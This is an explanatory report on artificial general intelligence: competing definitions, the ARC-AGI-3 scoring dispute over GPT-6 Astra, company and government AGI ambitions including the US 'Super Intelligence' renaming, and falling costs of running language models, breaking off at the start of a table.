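# Artificial general intelligence as a research goal, and its predicted effects on war and society

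## What AGI and its disruption would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, unlike a program that does one thing well, such as playing chess. Several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build it. Meanwhile, the language models they sell have become cheaper and simpler to run. Many people infer from these two facts that armed forces, economies and political systems face rapid upheaval. The strength of that inference depends a good deal on how "AGI" and "upheaval" are defined, and neither term has a settled definition.

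### The systems in question

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the function predicts the next word of a text well. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google points out in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that predicting the next word takes more than grammar, because the word often depends on facts about the world. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and use tools.

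Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Training and inference differ enormously in scale. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A developer who only wants answers from Astra pays $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens.

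Astra's weights stay on servers that OpenAI or its partners control, and customers use the model over the internet. Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own machines. The developer of such an open-weight model cannot recall downloaded copies or monitor how people use them.

An agent is an LLM that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal by itself. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command, until the job is finished or something breaks. Engineers call the surrounding software a harness. The choice of harness accounts for a large part of the best-known AGI dispute of 2026.

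### Where the term came from, and four ways to define it

In the 1990s, when AI attracted little funding or interest, a small group of researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines used "AGI" as the name for their goal. Ben Goertzel, a member of the group, told Musser that anyone who talked that way then was considered "a nutcase". The group expected machines to go straight past the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point", to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field.

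Since then, the distinction between the two ideas has blurred. Agüera y Arcas thinks that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, and he would separate the breadth of a system's abilities from their level. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. By that reasoning, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. People also use "superintelligence" more loosely now. Caporal notes in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* that Meta's 2026 annual report defines it simply as AI that surpasses human intelligence. Since September 2026, US officials have used "super intelligence" for AI in general.

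**Economic work.** OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that such a system has to be good at many kinds of work and do them without a person directing each step. The definition is hard to apply because the charter doesn't list the work, specify whether manual jobs count, or give a rule for weighing an hour of surgery against an hour of data entry. In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI also describes AGI as "generally smarter than humans". That definition concerns ability rather than work, and a system could satisfy it long before it outperformed anybody at a job.

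**Performance by generality.** In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a grid for classifying AI systems instead of a single threshold for AGI. Its axes are performance, or how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality, the range of tasks at which it reaches that standard. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likens the scheme to the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. A general system is "Competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it beats everyone. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is Virtuoso but narrow. The general systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent, according to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*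 (2025).

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that "narrow" and "general" are too few categories to describe a system's breadth, and propose five degrees instead. More relevant to war, Morris and colleagues do not require an AGI to have a body. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that physical skill adds to a system's generality but is not necessary for it. An AGI in this sense might plan a logistics operation expertly but be unable to load a lorry.

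**A profile of human abilities.** *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It uses ten abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists derived from decades of mental testing. Each ability is worth 10% of an "AGI Score", and only a system that scores 100% is AGI. A system with perfect marks in nine abilities but no long-term memory would score 90% and not qualify, regardless of how many jobs it had replaced.

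In practice, the method produced results close to this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the profile of systems from 2024 and 2025 as "jagged", with high marks in knowledge and severe deficits in areas including long-term memory storage. Those systems are now several generations old, so the result does not carry over to current models. The same paper identifies a gap in the definition, which has no component for acting independently. Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether doing well when prompted is enough.

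Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI because of AGI's "sci-fi baggage and hype" (quoted in Arena Magazine). In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeats an earlier essay's definition of powerful AI as a model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. He expects that by about 2027 computing clusters will be large enough to run millions of instances of such a model, each faster than a person. Fortune (2026) summarises this as a "country" with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel laureates.

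This is the highest bar of the four, and by the older usage it is already most of the way to superintelligence. It is also the only one that involves number and speed. A general staff with a million very good extra analysts is in a different position from a staff with one, so an argument about the effects of a million analysts does not automatically apply to a single analyst.

### One test, two scores

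ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, uses a fifth definition of AGI: the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The idea goes back to François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that ordinary benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can give a system with enough training data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) contrasts his position with the psychometric one. Chollet holds that tests should measure how a system copes with what it has not met before.

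ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in the series, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules, the goal and how to reach it by trial and error. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people. To set the human standard, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Earlier in 2026, the leading models did very poorly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

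OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, on 3 September 2026 that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", meaning that the test can no longer show improvement. ARC Prize published that figure and another, 62.7%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

Both scores are genuine, and the same model produced them. The difference lies in what the harness lets the model keep between moves.

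ARC Prize's Standard harness is deliberately minimal and identical for every company's model. It carries forward the notes a model writes openly but discards the private reasoning the model produces before each move. OpenAI had complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers found that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again at every move, and that the harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions, a technique known as compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

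Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which allows both. Memory seems to have mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra scored at least 96.7% with the Adapter at every reasoning setting, including "none", but only 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, depending on the setting.

Astra's 99.9% score is probably the right one for a customer who wants to know what it can do in a product, since OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning, but 62.7% is the right score for comparing companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should manage the games under the bare conditions, which is a judgement about what intelligence ought to require rather than a measurement. Much of the coverage mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admitted making the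 same mistake and gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison, which is still a very large jump in a couple of months.

Even a perfect score under the bare conditions would not have proved AGI, as ARC Prize had warned from the start, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. Playing them is also not economically valuable work, so the score is only indirectly relevant to OpenAI's charter. The launch announcement also reported two more relevant results, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of many steps. Those scores are hard to read as evidence that the model can do "most" economically valuable work, though neither test samples the economy as a whole.

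OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", though the announcement did not formally claim it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, made the same complaint in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) and judged that Astra met one or two of his own ten criteria. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

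AGI has existed for three years according to the argument Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made in 2023. It arrived in September by Brockman's standard, and is still some way off by Marcus's. They disagree much less about what Astra can do than about whether to call it AGI.

### What would count as disruption

Military disruption is a change in who can win wars, or in who can use threats to keep opponents from acting (deterrence) or make them give something up (coercion). A tool can spread to every army in the world without causing such a change. For example, if two rivals both halve the time they take to find targets, a war between them may become faster and bloodier while neither gains an advantage.

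Societal disruption is a rapid change in work, income, public safety or political power. Speed matters because most economies have absorbed the loss of whole occupations over a couple of generations, but the same loss in five years would be harder to absorb. A system's generality is not enough to cause such change. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a technology that changes society broadly must also keep improving, spread through the whole economy and lead to inventions that build on it. Deployment (putting a model into regular use in one organisation) and diffusion (its spread from one organisation to the next) both take time, which test scores do not measure.

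With these terms in hand, the popular inference comes apart into four claims, any of which can be false while the others are true.

- **Companies and governments are pursuing AGI.** They might be pursuing it and never succeed, or be using the word to attract investors.
- **LLMs are becoming easier to deploy.** This concerns models that exist now. It could stop, or it could continue for years without bringing AGI any closer.
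- **AGI would transform war and society.** Perhaps it would, or perhaps slow steps elsewhere (factories, laws, training, trust) would hold the effects down to the pace of earlier technologies.
- **AGI will arrive soon.** If it takes forty years, the upheaval may be real and there is still time to prepare for it.

Easier deployment is somewhat separate from the other three. Cheap, widely available models might disrupt policing or office work without AGI, and wide availability might also weaken any one country's military lead, since its rivals can download the same weights. The claims about transformation and arrival can be combined only if "AGI" means the same thing in both. Someone who uses Agüera y Arcas's definition to show that AGI is here, and then Amodei's to show what it will do, is describing two different things. Under Agüera y Arcas's weaker definition, the claim about transformation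 can already be checked against what has happened since general systems went on sale in 2023.

Different kinds of evidence bear on each claim. Charters, company filings and government statements are good evidence that someone is pursuing AGI, but weak evidence that they will achieve it. Prices, hardware requirements and the quality of open-weight models show how easy deployment has become. Whether AGI would transform war and society is mostly a matter of theoretical argument, because nobody can test it by experiment. Wargames show how people, or present models, behave in an imagined crisis, which helps to identify mechanisms but not to estimate how likely they are. Controlled trials and field records from armies, firms and police forces are the firmest evidence, but they concern the systems in use at the time, and applying them to AGI requires a further assumption each time. Predictions of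 AGI's arrival rest on expert forecasts and measured trends, such as the growing length of the tasks that models can complete, and the main check on these is how earlier forecasts turned out.

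## Who says they are building AGI

The first of the four claims is the easiest to document because the companies have repeatedly put their aims in writing. There is much less written evidence of governments' aims than talk of an "AGI race" suggests, and it has become harder to interpret since the US government started calling ordinary AI "super intelligence".

### What the companies have said

When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It adopted the term AGI in its 2018 charter, which commits it to trying to build AGI directly but also counts its mission as fulfilled if its work helps someone else do so. OpenAI added a profit-seeking arm in 2019. In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI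 "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond that, at superintelligence.

Google DeepMind has had the goal for longer. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with a plan to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in 2014. DeepMind's short mission statement is now to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", without the word AGI, but its researchers use the term freely and published a long paper on AGI safety in April 2025.

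Meta has changed its wording more than most. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's long-term aim was to build general intelligence and release it openly. Eighteen months later he published a letter about "personal superintelligence", an assistant that knows its user well and helps with whatever they want to do. He contrasted this with unnamed rivals' plans to automate all valuable work, though both would need a very capable model. He also warned that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released.

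Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023 to "understand the true nature of the universe". He said at the time that he meant to build an AGI, and that a sufficiently curious one would find humanity too interesting to destroy. Anthropic avoids the term "AGI" and describes its mission as helping the world through the transition to "transformative AI". The difference is one of vocabulary, since the "powerful AI" described by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, is more capable than AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

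In China, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that "our destination is AGI". Alibaba, which runs shops and sells cloud computing, adopted the goal later. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was the company's first aim in AI. Within days, Alibaba announced plans to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. By September, Wu was describing AGI as a starting point on the way to artificial superintelligence.

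OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba all raised their stated target from AGI to superintelligence during 2025. Their leaders may have come to think AGI was nearly achieved, or the term "AGI" may have stopped impressing people. The companies' statements don't show which explanation is right.

### Two attempts to count the projects

The famous companies are only part of the field. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), written for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to list every active AGI project in the world. It drew on 11 technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings and many web searches, and found 45 projects in 30 countries.

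The institute repeated the survey three years later. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 projects in 37 countries, up from 45 projects in the first survey. Most of the increase came from better searching. The second survey added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code, along with tips from readers of the first. These sources also turned up projects that Baum had missed in 2017, which raised the count for that year to 70 projects in 36 countries. Thirteen of those 70 had stopped by 2020 and 15 others had appeared, a net increase of two.

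About half of the 72 projects were in private corporations, and universities had the next largest share. Only nine had identifiable military connections, fewer than in 2017. These were mostly basic research, and many of the academic projects that aimed to advance knowledge took money from military research agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research. Such grants show that military funders were interested in the science, but not that anyone was designing a weapon around AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no major strategic military programme, and they inferred from the absence of large government projects that no government was then aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage.

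That inference is limited by the search, which covered public material, mainly in English. The search would have missed a secret programme or a Chinese one that published only in Chinese, so both surveys call their totals lower bounds.

The surveys are out of date, as the second came two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Even in 2020, a simple count left out large differences in size, since the largest projects had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest. Two of the four largest, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were Swiss-based academic efforts to model the brain, and both have since ended. Anyone who repeated the count today would first have to decide whether training a large general-purpose model counts as an AGI project. If it does, the list would include firms that have never used the term.

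### The Pentagon's AGI committee

The clearest official mention of AGI in the United States is in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy. The act requires senior Pentagon leaders to form a panel on the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). An earlier Senate bill called the panel the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", according to Congress Docket, a legislation tracker, but its name in the final law is the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

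The text of section 1535, which AGORA reproduces in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives the committee a great deal to think about and nothing to build. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are its co-chairs, and the deputy heads of the armed services sit on it. They have to

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that "approach or achieve" AGI;
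- analyse which technologies might lead to AGI, from current models and agents to chips that imitate neurons;
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and develop defences against their use of it;
- work out how commanders could keep oversight of advanced AI, and how people could override it.

The law defines "artificial intelligence" by reference to an earlier act but does not define AGI. The committee therefore has to choose among existing definitions to judge whether China is pursuing AGI, and its answer could depend heavily on which one it picks.

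The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part of the report open to the public. Its authority ends on 31 December 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public evidence as of 30 June that the Pentagon had created the committee on time or that it had held a first meeting. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that neither happened. They worried more that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and may meet only three or four times before the report is due, which would tempt its busy members to hand the work to subordinates.

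Congress has shown some interest in keeping the committee going. On 3 March Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking for a staff briefing within 60 days. In the letter, published by his office as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Banks suggests that the committee study whether AI that speeds up AI research could give one country a lasting lead, and how the United States would detect covert development in secret data centres.

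The officials who run the Pentagon's AI work have written about using commercial AI rather than about AGI. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force by building on the pace of commercial innovation. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), given to a House subcommittee on 14 May, also argued that the department should use what private companies develop and avoid competing with them. Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had a seat on the steering committee by law, but his statement mentioned neither the committee nor AGI, six weeks after the deadline.

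The US armed forces have a documented policy of adopting AI quickly and a legal duty to prepare for AGI, but neither is a programme to build AGI. Stanley described plans for data centres that could train very large models on classified material, so the Pentagon is not only a customer. However, a large model trained on military data would not necessarily be general in any sense relevant here.

### "Super intelligence" by executive order

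On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". It doesn't change the wording of existing regulations, contracts and grants.

The 29 September order gives "Super Intelligence" exactly the scope that "artificial intelligence" has in existing law, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. That law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. The order's use of the term therefore does not imply that the government has superintelligent machines in the technical sense, or expects to have them soon.

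The stated reasons for the change are about presentation. Trump had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Hindustan Times describes the new name as an attempt to improve AI's public image, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. The order does argue that frontier systems far exceed what the field's founders envisioned. That may well be true, but the order gives no test for distinguishing those systems from others and applies the new name to all AI systems.

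The president's science adviser has 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities of the newest systems. If Congress adopted one, the phrase could take on a narrower meaning and become informative again.

The Pentagon followed on 13 November, when it renamed Stanley's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* quotes his promise to use "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain". The aim of an "AI-first" force has become an "SI-First" military, but the department's release, carried by Soldier Systems Daily (2026), says existing programmes "will continue uninterrupted". These include the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 project to identify objects in drone footage. Marine Corps guidance of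 23 October, described in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), says that SI covers the same technologies as AI and that the rules on security, privacy and purchasing are unchanged. Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts find the term "more aspirational than accurate".

On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force, which despite its name is a coordinating group of four officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, its task is to keep America ahead in the technology and to manage the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority the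 role carried. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* describes the group's first meeting, where it ordered a report on risks including cybersecurity and biosecurity and planned a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, both sensible measures for existing models.

The Force followed an accord that Trump and executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed on the same day as the renaming order. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* describes the accord's commitments to outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what models can do. The accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force, and nothing published so far gives the Force a role in enforcing it. The accord's title also contains "superintelligence", so a future historian who searched government papers for that word would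 find a surge in late 2026 and could easily misread it.

### What Chinese state documents contain

The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is also ambiguous. It can mean "general-purpose AI", which describes any model that handles many tasks. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's second-highest decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to its risks. Some English-language readers took this as a commitment to AGI, but it came five months after ChatGPT's release and might equally have been a call to catch up with general-purpose chatbots.

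China's more detailed plans are mostly about applications. The State Council's 2017 plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but set no target for AGI. The government could still encourage companies such as DeepSeek to pursue AGI without making it a goal in its own plans, and a military programme would be unlikely to appear in a document about factories and hospitals. In the letter, Banks treats how China "conceptualize[s] the opportunities and risks" of AGI as an open question for the steering committee, which seems fair given the public evidence.

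### What a stated goal proves

It is easy to claim to be building AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues found so many projects that claimed a focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it that they listed them separately. They also noticed that many corporate projects were preparing to sell AGI as a product, while few gave profit as a goal. Companies have obvious reasons to say they are building AGI. The prospect of a machine that can do most paid work helps justify a very high share price, and engineers who could earn good money anywhere may prefer to work on something historic.

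Spending is harder to fake than a stated goal. Stanley reports that leading AI laboratories raised more than $120 billion in 2025, and that private capital spending on AI infrastructure exceeded $400 billion that year. This is strong evidence that companies expect to sell a lot more AI. It is much weaker evidence of which companies expect AGI and which expect only a large and profitable software business, because a data centre that could train an AGI can also serve today's customers. Alibaba, for example, can rent its new servers to firms with no interest in AGI.

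Spending that would be wasted without AGI is stronger evidence that a company is serious about building it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors still put in billions. When DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said its goal was AGI, his hedge fund was paying for the work and he had no immediate plans to seek outside money, so he had less reason than most to say it for effect.

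A dated target is more informative than a mission statement because outsiders can check whether it was met. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI was aiming for "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and added that "we may totally fail at this goal". The target gives employees a goal to work toward, but OpenAI also has a commercial motive for announcing it, since the company needs to raise enormous sums before 2028. An automated AI researcher would do the work of only one occupation. It would lead to AI that can do the charter's "most economically valuable work" only on the further assumption that the automated researcher would then invent the rest.

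Companies have also had a commercial interest in how AGI is defined. Under OpenAI's original partnership with Microsoft, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Both evidently took that possibility seriously, and neither was willing to let the other decide alone.

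This evidence makes it very likely that several companies sincerely mean to build AGI, whatever else they want, but it is little evidence that they will succeed. DeepMind's founders were just as sincere in 2010, and so were Goertzel and his colleagues, who had much less money.

### Whether AGI is a good goal

Some researchers think the field should drop AGI as a goal, even if it is achievable. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors, gives the fullest argument for this and identifies six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the term assume they want the same thing, when one may want a tireless office worker and another a model of the human mind. A related trap is the "goal lottery", in which researchers adopt a goal because of funding, fashion or luck and later mistake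 its popularity for merit.

Perhaps the most practical idea from Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is "generality debt". A developer who promises a system that can do anything can put off deciding what it is for, who will use it and how to tell whether it works. Those decisions still have to be made later, when a hospital or an army has to use the system. The researchers would prefer specific goals, a variety of approaches and more say for people outside computer science.

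Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years and left to start his own company, objects to the concept itself. He holds that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only because we can't imagine the problems we are unable to solve. In a public argument with Hassabis in December 2025, he calculated that almost every conceivable visual task is beyond any human brain. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, and so 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of sorting those inputs into "yes" and "no". A brain with 10^14 connections, each described by 32 bits, has at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) possible configurations, which is a tiny fraction of that number.

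The arithmetic is right, but Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Nearly all of those sorting rules are random, and nobody would want to learn them. The usual definitions of AGI require a system to match people across the range of problems people care about, not to solve every conceivable problem. LeCun's point is a fair objection to the word "general", but it barely affects OpenAI's charter, because "economically valuable work" consists of human specialities.

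A better reply to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is that general methods have worked well over the past decade. Researchers once built separate systems for translation, summarising and answering questions, until large models trained to predict text overtook many of them at once. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, had argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which use more computing power tend to beat methods built around human knowledge of a particular problem. That is a good reason to study general methods but a weaker reason to make AGI the measure of success, since a laboratory can train a general model and still state precisely which jobs it should do and how well. Generality debt remains a fair complaint against laboratories that train general models without stating this.

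### Calls to slow down

In an essay published on 12 September 2026 and quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." This seemed at odds with the goal of building AGI. Musk and Altman also backed calls for a slowdown while researchers, regulators and companies develop stronger safeguards.

The sentence is about pace and presupposes that the companies will keep improving their models. The accord that Amodei signed later that month concerns checks on models and includes no promise to stop short of any level of ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI therefore still have the goals they had in August. A slower pace would matter a good deal to anyone trying to prepare, but it would not change what the companies are preparing for. It might also benefit the leading companies commercially, since a slowdown that binds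 everyone preserves their lead. But companies that depend on investors' impatience take some risk by asking for a slowdown. OpenAI once went further, promising in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it.

On 23 September the Pentagon's Stanley rejected a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", though Musk and Altman had joined the appeal and Amodei had addressed his "we" to more than one company. Stanley's position is slightly odd, since his own testimony had never mentioned AGI, but it makes sense if he wants the best commercial models as soon as possible and doesn't much mind whether their makers call their goal AGI.

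Senator Bernie Sanders would change the goal as well. On the same day, he introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place, and he has urged Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a ban on superintelligence, by which he means machines that surpass people. A ban on "super intelligence" would cover every AI system in the country under the definition Trump signed six days after Sanders introduced the bill.

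## How much easier it has become to deploy language models

To use an LLM regularly, an organisation needs a model, hardware to run it on, and either a connection to somebody else's servers or its own copy. It also needs data for the model to work with, security approval, and staff who can tell when the output is wrong. Models and computation have become much cheaper, and anyone can download a good model in an afternoon. There is little sign of a similar fall in the cost of preparing data, getting approval or checking answers. Deployment has therefore eased much less for a defence ministry, which has to do all three, than for a student with a laptop.

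### The price of a fixed level of ability

Companies sell access to hosted models by the token. To track how prices change, researchers pick a score on a benchmark (a standard test) and compare the cost of matching it at different dates. They hold the score fixed because this year's best model is better than last year's, so comparing only the two models' prices is of little use.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measured how quickly the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks, using data up to early 2025. It found the cheapest model that reached each score at each date, then fitted a trend line to the prices. In March 2023 the original GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024 Phi 4, a small model, cost $0.12 per million tokens and beat GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across all the benchmarks and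 scores, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The fastest falls all began after January 2024, so they are based on only about a year of data.

Altman gave a lower estimate, a tenfold price drop each year, in a February 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes. As an example, he wrote that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but in Epoch's data GPT-4o launched at a fifth of GPT-4's price. Only GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, comes close to a 150-fold drop.

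Tokens are also a poor unit for the newest systems. Reasoning models write out long private working before they answer, so an answer made of cheap tokens can still be expensive. Epoch left them out of its calculation for that reason. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole benchmark runs instead, multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. The researchers, at MIT's FutureTech group, then fitted

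log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. Between April 2024 and November 2025, among the models that offered the best value, cost fell about 5 times a year on GPQA Diamond and 12 times on a mathematics test. It also fell about 5 times on a programming test, but that estimate rests on 13 data points, and its margin of error includes no fall at all. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the range as 5 to 10 times a year, and credit better algorithms with about a threefold fall a year. Cheaper chips and stiffer competition account for the rest.

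Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on an early ARC-AGI test. This cost can rise even as prices fall. If the price per token falls tenfold but setting a new record takes a hundred times as many tokens, the total cost rises tenfold.

Epoch returned to the question in September 2026. This time Luke Emberson and David Roodman counted the tokens used and searched for the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives their example of o3, which answered about 81% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna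 did as well for $0.0004 per question. The price falls fastest when a score is new, at 66% a quarter, and the rate slows to 32% after two years. As Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes, the average fall is much faster than the long-run averages for DNA sequencing and lithium batteries, though the answer to a multiple-choice question has much narrower uses than a battery.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimate of the fall in prices, based on all the models on sale rather than only the cheapest. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a scale of ability built from 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a fixed level of ability fell by about 40% a year, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%, but it did not fall during 2026. The August version of the paper also estimated the change in price per completed task,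 but Zhu withdrew that result in November because the data could not show whether the price had fallen or risen. Its token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and most of the prices were older.

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Typical fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
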